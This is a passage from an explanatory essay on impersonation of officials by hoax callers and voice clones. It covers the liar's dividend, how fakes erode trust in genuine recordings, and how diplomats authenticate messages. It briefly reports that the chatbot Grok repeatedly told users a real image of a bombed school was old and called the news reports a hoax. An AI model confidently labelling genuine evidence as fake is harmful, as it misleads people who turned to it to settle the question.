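Cardin said afterwards that the deception had become clear "immediately". The security office said suspicion came only with the questions. Its account is more believable because it was meant to prepare other senators' staff for the same trick. On that account, Cardin believed at the start of the call that he was talking to Kuleba, and the case is a 2, though the call ended before it did any known harm.

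Nobody has established who impersonated Kuleba. He was "99 percent sure" it was Russian pranksters, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), while R. David Edelman, a former White House cybersecurity official, saw a "sophisticated intelligence operation" by people who understood how Kuleba and the senator normally communicated. The use of AI is also an inference, but a strong one, because the live picture and voice both matched a man the senator knew.

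Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation* reports that people briefed on the investigation thought the aim was propaganda, such as goading Cardin into endorsing a major escalation of the war. If so, the caller had the same problem as the forgers of Cold War cables, who had to include a scandalous sentence and gave themselves away with it. An impersonator on a call has to get the target to say the sentence, and must ask for it before the target loses patience.

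Impersonators were using this approach before generative AI. In 2018 someone posing as a Latvian diplomat contacted the staff of another senator, Jeanne Shaheen, asked about American sanctions on Russia, and tried to set up a call between her and Latvia's foreign minister.

### The pranksters who needed no AI

Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, two Russians who perform as Vovan and Lexus, telephone famous people under false names and publish the recordings. According to EUvsDisinfo, they began with Russian celebrities, then turned to Ukrainian leaders after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and then to Western leaders.

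*Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists 20 successful hoax calls to leaders between 2003 and March 2022. It attributes 14 to Vovan and Lexus, one of them only tentatively. They posed as Volodymyr Zelensky to Emmanuel Macron, as Ukraine's then-president Petro Poroshenko to Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and as the UN secretary-general to Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, who talked for ten minutes. Boris Johnson, while British foreign secretary, talked for 18 minutes with a caller posing as Armenia's prime minister and discussed the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The other six calls came mostly from radio hosts and comedians, including two Miami disc jockeys who got past several Cuban officials to reach Fidel Castro.

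Walker said the security failures had been broadly procedural until then, and warned that AI voices and video would make such calls more convincing. The list does not measure how often hoax calls work, because it leaves out failed calls and successful ones that the caller kept secret. Pranksters publish their calls because they want an audience, but a spy who had spent 18 minutes talking to a foreign secretary would not publish the recording.

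The impersonators usually gained access through office routine. In March 2022, someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, soon joined a video call with someone posing as the Ukrainian prime minister. Each office in such a chain assumes that the previous one has checked the sender's identity. The British government blamed the Russian state for that call and for one to the home secretary, Priti Patel. The two impersonators say that they choose their own targets and have no ties to Russian intelligence.

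Several impersonators called soon after an election or a change of office, when leaders expect calls from strangers and don't yet know the other person's voice, number or staff. A caller posing as Zelensky reached Macron within days of Zelensky's election, and one posing as Armenia's prime minister reached Johnson in the month the real one took office. In December 2005 a Spanish radio station reached Bolivia's newly elected president, Evo Morales, by posing as Spain's prime minister. Rubio's first days in office and Burnham's first weeks fit the same pattern.

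Former leaders are also useful disguises because they have no foreign ministry to arrange their calls, so an unfamiliar address causes less surprise. In 2024 David Cameron, then foreign secretary, had a video call and exchanged several texts with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, who had left office five years earlier. Angela Merkel took a call from another Poroshenko impersonator, with interpreting from the German Foreign Ministry, according to DW's *Russian pranksters posing as Ukraine's ex-leader call Merkel*. Interpreting hides much of what an impersonator might get wrong from the listener.

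#### Was it a deepfake?

In June 2022 the mayors of several European cities took video calls from someone who looked and sounded like Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. The invitations to the mayors of Budapest and Madrid came from an address that imitated the Kyiv mayor's office, according to Fortune (2022). Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, ended the call after "several strange, suspiciously provocative questions". The caller's questions also made Franziska Giffey in Berlin suspicious. Michael Ludwig in Vienna finished the conversation without noticing anything wrong.

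Berlin's city government at first blamed a deepfake. Journalists at the German television programme Kontraste then matched the pictures to a real interview Klitschko had given that spring and concluded that someone had re-edited the footage. Vovan and Lexus later said they had made the calls.

A similar dispute had followed a series of calls in 2021, when European politicians said that a deepfake of Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, had tricked them. The pranksters told The Verge that they had used makeup and obscure camera angles, according to Zeus News, and The Verge's reporter found that Stolyarov bore a passing resemblance to Volkov. Both sides have a motive for their version, since being fooled by a deepfake is less embarrassing for a politician than being fooled by makeup, and a prankster would rather be admired for his acting than for his software.

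| Impersonation | Did it use AI? | How the impostor got in | What raised doubts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's prime minister to Wallace (2022) | None reported | Email that one ministry forwarded to another | The questions | 2 |
| Klitschko to European mayors (2022) | Disputed, probably not | Imitation of his office's address | The questions; in Vienna, nothing | 2 |
| Kuleba to Cardin (2024) | Probably | Email in the name of a man he had met | The questions | 2 |
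| Wiles to senators and executives (2025) | Possibly, for the voice | Contacts from her phone | Ignorance, odd requests, clumsy English | 2 |
| Rubio to ministers (2025) | Yes | Display name on Signal | Unknown | – |
| Wiles to Burnham (2026) | None reported | Text messages | Unknown | 2 |

With or without AI, in every case where the cause of suspicion is known, it was something the impostor wrote or asked, not a flaw in the face or voice. None of these cases is known to have reached 3, but some frauds on private victims have, such as the one with a fake prime minister of Singapore. One reason is that a bank transfer leaves a record of the loss, while nobody can measure what a foreign service learns from a careless answer.

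### A voice the listener knew

In May 2026, Vovan and Lexus called Deividas Matulionis, national security adviser to Lithuania's president, posing as Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. They released the recordings on 1 July. This was a harder test because Matulionis knew Umerov personally. He told the news site Delfi that the callers had apparently used AI to reproduce Umerov's voice and that he had been "almost certain" he was talking to Umerov, according to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*. An adviser to Estonia's president also took a call from the fake Umerov.

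The case is a clear 2 because Matulionis confirms that he believed the caller. It is less clear how long he believed it. The razomua.media article reports that he was convinced for nearly three months, but the call was in May and the release was on 1 July, at most two months later. Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026) reports him saying that the Lithuanians contacted their Ukrainian counterparts after the call to check the information. If they did that promptly, he may have learned the truth within days.

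He inferred that the voice was cloned, and he has the same motive for saying so as the politicians who blamed a deepfake of Volkov. The inference is more likely to be right in 2026 than it was in 2021, because good voice cloning now costs almost nothing and a caller who can use it has little reason to rely on acting.

Matulionis also said that he had given away nothing confidential. Officials who have been on such calls nearly always say this, and usually nobody else can check. This call was recorded, though the pranksters chose what to release. Matulionis spoke about Ukrainian drones straying into the Baltic states and plans to strengthen air defences with the help of Ukrainian specialists. According to the pranksters, he also said that Lithuania avoids criticising Kyiv in public. None of this is necessarily secret, but Moscow would like to hear it from the president's adviser.

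#### What listening experiments show

Laboratory results make his mistake easy to understand. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a voice clone for the original speaker about 80% of the time, which is the most relevant figure for impersonating a known official.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Nadine Lavan and colleagues played listeners human voices, clones of particular people, and synthetic voices not based on a particular person, and asked them to judge whether each was human or AI. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices to be human, compared with 58% of the clones and 41% of the other synthetic voices. Real voices were only 1.07 times as likely as clones to be judged human, so a listener's judgment that a voice is human is almost no evidence that it isn't a clone.

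Both experiments used voices that the volunteers didn't know. Matulionis and Cardin had each met the man the caller was imitating, but both still believed the voice. Two cases can't show how often familiarity helps. An official who recognises a bad clone may never mention it, so the known cases are mostly ones where the voice was good enough to deceive.

The volunteers were also listening for fakes, whereas a minister on a call is listening to the argument, often over a poor line, and has usually been told by an assistant who the caller is. The FBI advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but warns that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical". In the cases above, word choice was a more useful clue than tone.

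### What AI adds to a private forgery

AI reduces the need for a skilled mimic. Stolyarov could play Volkov because he looked somewhat like him, and the gang that impersonated France's defence minister needed a silicone mask and a man willing to perform in it. Each disguise suited only one person. With cloning software, the same caller can impersonate both Kuleba and Umerov, and needs only a recording of each, which is easy to find for an official. According to Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice*, Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says 30 seconds of audio is enough.

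Generative AI also lets a forgery respond to its target. The letter that East German intelligence sent a French official in 1957 in Elim O'Shaughnessy's name could not answer questions, nor could the tape that Crass assembled from speeches. A live clone can follow the target's interests and return to a subject, although this gives the target a chance to test it. The Rubio impostor avoided that risk by leaving voicemails. By 2024, it had become easier to use a false face and a false voice in the same live call, according to Rachel Tobac, a security specialist interviewed by SecurityWeek. Vovan and Lexus had once managed this only with makeup or recut footage.

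The third gain is in the number of people whom one forger can approach. If each recipient independently has a chance *s* of believing a message, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients believes it is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If each person approached has a 5% chance of being deceived (*s* = 5%), an impersonator has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once with five people and a 92% chance with 50. A human mimic could make five calls in a day, while software can leave 50 voicemails in an hour, each with the recipient's name and a subject they care about.

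But every recipient can also report the message. If each has a one-in-five chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 33% with five recipients and about one in 70,000 with 50. The State Department warned every American embassy within about three weeks after the false Rubio account was created, although the account may have contacted as few as five people.

Being able to contact many people at once therefore helps some forgers much more than others. A swindler needs only one payment before the warning goes out, and can start again under another name the next day. A foreign intelligence service that wants a minister to keep talking for months has good reason to write only to him, so it gains little from being able to write to 50 people. It does gain the ability to imitate a voice, but it still has to find the minister's number and a reason to call.

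## What happens to genuine statements when fakes are common?

A foreign minister who finds a voicemail from Marco Rubio today has reason to doubt it, even if Rubio left it. Forgers keep whatever they gain from a fake, but part of the harm falls on officials who send genuine messages. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that deepfakes lowered support for the politicians in them, even among viewers who suspected the footage, and that fact-checks did not fully undo the harm.

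### How far to trust a clip that looks real

Suppose a viewer inspects a clip and finds nothing wrong with it. The chance that it is genuine depends on how well the viewer spots fakes, but also on how many fakes are about. Let *r* be the share of clips that are fake, *g* the chance that a genuine clip passes inspection and *f* the chance that a fake passes. Then

trust in a clip that passes = (1−*r*)*g* / [(1−*r*)*g* + *rf*]

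The numerator counts the genuine clips that pass, and the denominator counts all clips that pass. The viewer is equally skilled in every row of the table below, where 95% of genuine clips and half of the fakes pass (*g* = 0.95, *f* = 0.5).

| Share of clips that are fake | Chance a clip is genuine if it passes | Chance a clip is genuine if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 47.4% |
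| 20% | 88.4% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 9.1% |

Trust in a clip that passes drops below 90% once fakes make up more than about 17% of the total. The inputs are illustrative but plausible. With the error rates that Shykula and colleagues measured, the threshold is about 15%.

When fakes are common, a viewer who acts only on clips that are at least 90% likely to be genuine may ignore real statements. If 20 of 100 clips are fake, on average 86 pass inspection, 76 genuine and 10 fake. Only 88% of the clips that pass are genuine, so the viewer ignores them all, including the 76 real statements. Forgers as a group may still do well with less suspicious people. If each fake becomes half as likely to succeed but the number of fakes rises tenfold, five times as many succeed.

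The last column shows why people who call a clip fake because of some oddity are so often wrong. When fakes are rare, nine in ten clips that look fake are genuine, because real clips far outnumber fakes and some have oddities such as bad lighting. When half of all clips are fake, a clip that looks fake usually is, which makes a false accusation easier to believe.

How sure a person needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. It makes sense to obey a warning to leave a building if

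trust × harm avoided > cost of leaving

so someone who might die by staying should go even if the warning is probably a fake. In June 2025 Israel warned residents of parts of Tehran to evacuate before air strikes. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe people trying to work out whether a warning was real while AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages circulated beside the genuine ones. The warnings asked millions to leave with little or no time, some of them at night during a communications blackout, so leaving was hard even for those who believed them. Alimardani and Rigot trace the distrust mainly to the long record of official lying on both sides. AI added to a doubt that was already there.

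The formula treats every clip as equally likely to be fake before inspection, which nobody does in practice. A video on a foreign ministry's own website is much less likely to be fake than one on a week-old Telegram account. Context also matters, as it did in Ukraine in 2022, and so does repeated contact between colleagues. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that a fake's believability does not depend only on its technical quality, which is a reason to distrust estimates based on inspection alone.

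Nobody knows *r* either. Fact-checkers' figures cover only items that had already aroused suspicion. If people judge clips by their source, trust could stay high for official channels and collapse for anonymous ones, which would hurt people who leak recordings of governments more than the governments themselves.

### Why cheap messages carry little information

If liars and honest people send a message equally often, hearing it leaves the listener as uncertain as before. A message carries information only when liars are less likely than honest people to send it, usually because it would be too expensive for them or because somebody would punish them afterwards. For example, lying in court costs a witness no money, but perjury can lead to prison.

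In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal gets its meaning from convention, and a deceitful government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe because it seems tied to the facts. A promise of peace is a signal, while moving tanks away from a border is closer to an index, since a government planning to attack would want to keep them there.

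For most of the last century, a recording of a leader's voice was close to what Jervis calls an index of what the leader had said. Some people could fake one, as Crass did by patiently editing tape, but the result sounded odd. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) partly attributes past trust in video to the cost and time of faking it, and reports the philosopher Don Fallis's argument that videos will carry less information once deepfakes are cheap. Recordings are turning from indices into what Jervis calls signals.

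James Fearon, also a political scientist, asked in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) how a government can make a threat believable. It can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or its leader can tie his own hands by making the threat in public, so that he will suffer at home if he backs down. Fearon was asking whether a leader means what he says, not whether he said it, but the same logic applies to forgery. A message is good evidence of its author if forgers would find it too expensive to send. When fabrication is almost free, the cost of delivery and the fear of punishment have to deter forgers, and a forger abroad has little to fear from an American regulator.

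Fearon's argument also suggests that if a leader can later call the recording of his threat a fake, he is less bound by the threat, and foreign governments have less reason to believe him. This matters much more for a remark in a closed room than for a speech in front of a thousand people. Rini makes a related point in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, arguing that people can trust testimony partly because the possibility of a recording turning up keeps witnesses honest.

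#### The prime minister's fingers

Binyamin Netanyahu's experience in March 2026 suggests that cheap fakes can push governments towards messages that are harder to forge. During the second week of the Iran war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister was dead. He gave a video press conference on 12 March, and people seized on a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. The next day somebody circulated a forged post in his office's name that called reports about his status "UNCONFIRMED" (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*).

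On 15 March he posted a video from a coffee shop, holding up both hands. The café published pictures of the visit, and its beams and shelves matched footage from the year before. On 16 March he filmed himself talking to people outdoors. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and again drew attention to his fingers. If any of these videos were fake, someone else would have had to take part in the lie, including, in the last one, a representative of a foreign government. In Jervis's terms, he was replacing signals with indices.

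Netanyahu's café video did not silence the doubters. Some now compared his ears with older photographs (Chopra, 2026, *What's real anymore?*), and others cited a detection tool that rated the video "96.9 percent AI-generated", though a deepfake detection company found no sign of manipulation. One short video had been enough for Zelensky in 2022, but Ukrainians wanted to believe him. Many of the people counting Netanyahu's fingers probably enjoyed the theory and lost nothing by being wrong. Nothing published shows that any government acted on the rumour.

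One leader's week is weak evidence of a general shift, and not every leader can give the more demanding kind of proof. A wartime leader who proves he is alive may also reveal where he is. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not appeared in public since his election when The National (2026) described AI users filling his absence with videos of a cardboard Khamenei, including one shared by a senior White House official.

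In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after President Ali Bongo, unseen for months, released a video. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), the military believed the video was fake, though it was real. Writing about deepfakes often cites the case, but the soldiers complained in their own broadcast that the address strengthened doubts about Bongo's fitness for office. That is an odd complaint about a video they thought was fake, and his evident illness may have mattered more than any suspicion of forgery.

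### The liar's dividend

Most of the examples so far involve honest people whom others doubted, but dishonest people can use the same doubt. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when people know that fakes are common. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they point out that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so a successful campaign to warn people also helps liars.

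*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the main test, a set of five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a response they had written for the politician. In four experiments, he either kept silent, said that nobody can tell what is true any more, or blamed his opponents for spreading a fake.

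Both false claims raised support for the politician when he used them against a written report. Pooled across the experiments, the increase was 0.17 standard deviations when he appealed to general uncertainty and 0.21 when he blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed him fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. He also gained support among the other party's supporters.

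The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for blaming opponents in November 2022. High partisan feeling just after an election may explain that gain. It may instead have been an early sign of the trend that Chesney and Citron predicted, since the share of participants unaware of deepfakes had fallen from 22% in early 2021 to 8%. The data can't separate the two explanations.

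It is less clear that the liar's dividend depends on fakes being common. In the remaining experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. The claim worked better than the apology, but its advantage over the denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians could always deny things, so talk of fakes may have added little.

Later researchers have found larger effects on video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Politicians who falsely called the clip a deepfake scored about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale of leadership ability than those who apologised.

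The experiment may overstate the dividend, because it compared lying with an apology for being drunk at work, which is easy to outperform, and had no group in which the politician kept silent. Only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came through participants' belief that someone had manipulated the clip. Most of the gain therefore had another source, probably that the liar had not confessed.

In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed people a genuine political video about the European Union's climate policy, followed by a bogus third-party fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both labels made the video less credible, and the effect lasted three days, but neither changed participants' views on the policy. People found the deepfake label less believable than the "inaccurate" label.

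These results are more consistent than they first appear. Calling a real video fake can reduce belief in it and helps a politician more than confessing, but it is doubtful that it helps more than saying nothing. All three teams collected their data by early 2024, before today's video generators appeared, so the protection that video gave in 2021 may be weaker now.

#### A politician's leaked conversation

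In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that rivals had used AI to make a leaked recording of him. The recording was authentic. In it, he and two others expressed views on the 2018 revolution that many Sudanese found offensive. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most popular comments under Ardol's post on X. Two commenters (1.9%) believed him, and 91.4% did not.

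The most common reason they gave was that AI could not produce speakers interrupting one another, using local slang and sharing private jokes while a navigation device talked in the background. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weak now. Others distrusted Ardol, and Mohamed concludes that commenters mostly judged by source and political loyalty. Popular comments under a disliked man's post are not a representative sample of the public, but he gained almost nothing there, which is closer to the American results for video than to the German ones.

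### Real evidence called fake in 2026

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing around 170 people by the Iranian authorities' count, most of them children. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad called it AI-generated, but verification showed it was authentic. For years, the Iranian state had dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

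The Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets published a real image of the destroyed school. When X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, about the image, it wrongly told them the picture was old. Other claims online tied the image to a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*, Grok repeated the mistake for hours and called the news reports a hoax. BOOM reported that Grok also told users Netanyahu's press conference was AI-generated, citing the six fingers after fact-checkers had explained them. This kind of error is more damaging from a chatbot than from a neighbour, because people had turned to the chatbot to settle the question.

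Governments also weakened their own evidence. The Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodstained schoolbag, which gave people who doubted a real massacre a fake to point to. Netanyahu's official account posted a video that used an AI voice to show him addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The statement was genuine, since the words came from his own office, but a viewer who noticed the synthetic voice would have rejected it and had one more reason to doubt the next one.

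Heads of state also made broader dismissals. President Trump wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the images. Some were fakes, including the videos of the Abraham Lincoln. Yet Iranian strikes had damaged a terminal at Dubai airport, and an AI mock-up of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened", an analyst told The National. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in October, four days after riots in France, President Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the riots, without identifying the images. He may well have been right about some of them.

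Ardol disowned one particular recording, which others could check, but neither president made such a specific claim. A statement that some unnamed pictures are fake is almost impossible to disprove, and Soviet forgers avoided specific allegations for the same reason.

### Have people adapted before?

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that alarm about deepfakes is overdone. He says that people learn from recordings because social norms govern those who make and publish them, and that the long history of doctored photographs makes deepfakes less novel than they seem. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* concludes from this that deepfakes show people sometimes break those norms, but pose no general threat to knowledge. It adds that the collapse that seemed imminent in 2018 did not happen. Governments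 and newspapers also kept relying on documents after the photocopier was introduced.

Newspapers enforce the norms by punishing people who break them. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times dismissed a photographer, Brian Walski, for merging two of his pictures from Iraq. In 2006 Reuters withdrew all 920 photographs by a freelancer, Adnan Hajj, who had darkened the smoke in a picture of Beirut. Editing software had made such fakes easy to produce, but the newsrooms' penalties made them risky for photographers. A message that is easy to fake can still carry information when faking it is punished.

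The experiments give this view some support. Schiff and colleagues found that hearing a politician claim something was fake did not lower people's trust in the media compared with hearing nothing, and Grohmann and colleagues found no effect either. But trust had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of the Americans who heard no such claim said they trusted the media. Each participant also heard the claim only once or twice, so the experiments did not test long-term exposure.

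A newsroom can punish only its own staff. X announced in 2026 that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted unlabelled AI videos of war, but such videos kept spreading. Adapting to fakes also takes time away from other work. Chopra reports that Agence France-Presse had published more than 500 debunks by the start of April, about a month into the Iran war. The American government had effectively told satellite companies not to release images of the fighting, which deprived journalists of one of their best ways to check claims.

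Adaptation of this kind shifts trust from the recording to whoever vouches for it. That works for readers who trust RTVE, but it did nothing for those who preferred Grok. It also favours people with institutions behind them. Netanyahu could call on an ambassador, while Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, had to vouch for himself. Strangers decided that the garbled lettering on his blanket was a sign of AI, and he spent hours trying to convince them that he existed.

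## How should governments check that a message is real?

Unlike Saeed Ismail, who had nobody to vouch for him, a foreign minister has embassies, cipher clerks and a private office to show that a message is genuine. Governments have long relied on these, and most of their methods never depended on recognising a voice or a prose style.

### What proves who sent a diplomatic message

A new ambassador presents credentials, a letter in which one head of state vouches for the ambassador to another. From then on the host government knows the person. If a message from the ambassador seems odd, the host government can ask its own embassy in the ambassador's home country to confirm it.

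Formal notes arrive on embassy paper with a stamp or seal. The KGB could copy the paper and the markings, so the messenger who delivers a note is better evidence that it is real. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a courier carries an official document stating his status and the number of packages in the diplomatic bag, which the host government may not open. A secret key authenticates an encrypted cable, because nobody without the key can send a cable that decrypts into readable text.

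Cold War forgers mostly avoided these channels. They copied the look of a cable or letter and mailed the fake to an editor, who had probably never received a real one.

Staff on both sides arrange most calls between leaders, and this arrangement shows who is calling. Recognizing the other leader's voice used to be a second safeguard, but voice cloning has more or less removed it.

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The line carries text rather than voice, and staff operate it around the clock and test it every hour, according to The Independent's *Hello?* (2022). It now uses a secure form of email, according to Walker and Facini's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022).

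Under the United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government made the key tapes for its own messages and handed them to the other's embassy in its own capital. A message that decoded properly in Moscow therefore came from somebody with a copy of a tape the Americans had handed over in person. Each side also wrote in its own language, so the sender could not introduce translation errors. The two governments used Norwegian cipher machines because the manufacturer counted as neutral, according to Crypto Museum, although Norway belonged to NATO.

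| Channel | What proves the sender's identity | What AI weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Ambassador in person | Credentials, and a face the hosts know | Nothing |
| Note delivered by hand | The messenger, more than the seal | Style and layout, which proved little anyway |
| Courier | Official papers and an unopened bag | Nothing |
| Encrypted cable | A secret key | Nothing |
| Call arranged by staff | The arrangement between two offices | Recognition of the voice and face |
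| Washington–Moscow hotline | Keys exchanged in advance | Nothing, since it carries no voice |
| Call or text to a personal phone | A number or display name, and a familiar manner | The familiar manner, which was most of the proof |

The impersonators of Rubio, Wiles and Umerov used the channel in the last row. Officials won't give up their phones, because a text takes seconds and a formal note can take a day, so governments need to add some of the proof used in the upper rows to phone messages.

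### A call that skipped the checks

On 28 November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a man called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the people behind the attacks. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Zardari's staff put the call through without the usual verification because tensions were high.

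The air force went on its highest alert, and jets patrolled with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and a security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops to the Indian border. The alarm lasted nearly 24 hours. It began to lift after the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night and he denied making the call. The caller had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him. A diplomat who knew of the calls confirmed the newspaper's report to Reuters, according to RFE/RL.

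This case is a 3 on the success scale, and the caller did not need AI. The Mumbai attacks might have led to an alert anyway, but Pakistani officials attributed this one to the call.

The caller's number did not settle who had made the call. Pakistan's information minister said the call came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). India replied that nobody had called from the ministry's lines and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID, which is quite easy to do. Mukherjee said in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) that he had learned of the call from "friends from third countries". Pakistani investigators later told reporters that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant then on death row in Pakistan for the murder of the American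 journalist Daniel Pearl.

Under the procedure that the staff skipped, an official notes the number and the message, consults the foreign ministry, involves the other country's high commission (the equivalent of an embassy between Commonwealth countries), and calls back on the number given. Calling back would have reached the real ministry and exposed the caller if he had only faked the number on the display, but it would have reached him again if the number was his own. The high commission is the better check because the caller has no control over it.

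### The 1982 guidance and its present equivalents

The confidential guidance that accompanied the 1982 manual in the Reagan Library told American embassies how to make forgery harder, stop a forgery from surfacing and limit the damage afterwards. Most of its steps have an obvious modern version:

| What embassies had to do in 1982 | Present equivalent |
|---|---|
| Lock up letterheads, forms and stamps | Protect official accounts, passwords and signing keys |
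| Restrict staff rosters, contact lists and calendars | Protect personnel databases and the contacts on officials' phones |
| Show local editors examples of past forgeries | Warn the public and allied offices in advance |
| Ask the journalist for time | Ask newsrooms and platforms to wait, and publish a reply at once |
| Get the original, with its cover letter and wrapping | Save the first post, the account's details and the original file |
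| Send the text and its source to Washington | Send the file to a forensic laboratory and alert every embassy |
| Tell the affected government immediately | Call its foreign ministry on a number already on file |

The first step has lost the most force because forgers can now imitate a minister from public speeches, which a government can't lock away the way an embassy could lock away its letterheads. Contact lists are still worth protecting, since an impersonator can't generate the phone numbers in them. In July 2026 South Korea warned its diplomats that they could be at risk after thieves had spent ten months inside an education system (Fadilpašić, *South Korea warns diplomats they could be at risk following hack*, 2026).

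Asking editors to delay publication also works less well now. An editor could hold a photocopy for a day, but a clip on X has usually reached many people before anyone at an embassy hears of it. Getting the original is as important as ever. The guidance told officers not to write on a forged document, and the equivalent mistake now is to keep only a screenshot, which loses the file's metadata.

The last step in the table has changed least. After the Rubio messages, the State Department advised its staff to warn partners about fake accounts, according to Capital Brief. On 28 October 2026 Rustem Umerov, by then head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, said that strangers were writing to diplomats in his name to ask about international negotiations. Ukraine, Russia and the United States were then trying to agree on a date for ceasefire talks. He asked recipients not to reply if they had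 the slightest doubt, and to report the message to the Ukrainian side, according to InternetUA's *Умєров поскаржився на шахраїв, які пишуть від його імені дипломатам* (2026). That advice is sensible, but it relies on the recipient being suspicious, and Matulionis had almost no doubt when the fake Umerov called him.

#### Advice after the 2025 impersonations

The FBI's December 2025 advice relies more on trusted channels than on the recipient's instincts. It tells anyone who gets a message that appears to come from a senior official to find a number for that official independently and call it. If a known contact writes from a new number or app, the recipient should confirm the change on a platform the two have already used. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) also recommends using previously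 confirmed channels and being suspicious of anything urgent.

Both agencies also list signs of a fake. The FBI mentions distorted hands, odd shadows and lag in a caller's voice, and the Canadian agency mentions flat tone and choppy sentences. These signs will become less useful because each new generation of software removes some of them. Publishing them also shows forgers what to fix, which the 1982 guidance warned against. People who look for distorted hands will also find them in real footage, as happened to Netanyahu. Calling a known number to check a message will remain just as effective when the software improves.

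### How a digital signature works

A digital signature does for a file roughly what the exchanged tapes did for the hotline, except that anyone can check it. The sender has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the sender's device and a public key that everyone may know. Signing a statement then goes as follows:

1. Software turns the statement into a short number called a hash. Changing one comma, or one frame of a video, gives a completely different hash.
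2. The sender's device combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the file.
3. The recipient's software computes the hash of the file that arrived.
4. It applies the public key to the signature, which gives back the hash that the sender signed. If the two hashes match, somebody with the private key signed exactly this file.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the statement's hash is 4. The signature is 16, the remainder when 4⁷ (16,384) is divided by 33. The recipient cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a forger had altered the statement so that its hash was 5, the signature would still give 4 and the check would fail.

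Anyone can find the private key here, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the 7 follows from that. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Nobody is known to have split one of that size into its factors, and a perfect clone of the minister's voice doesn't help a forger do it.

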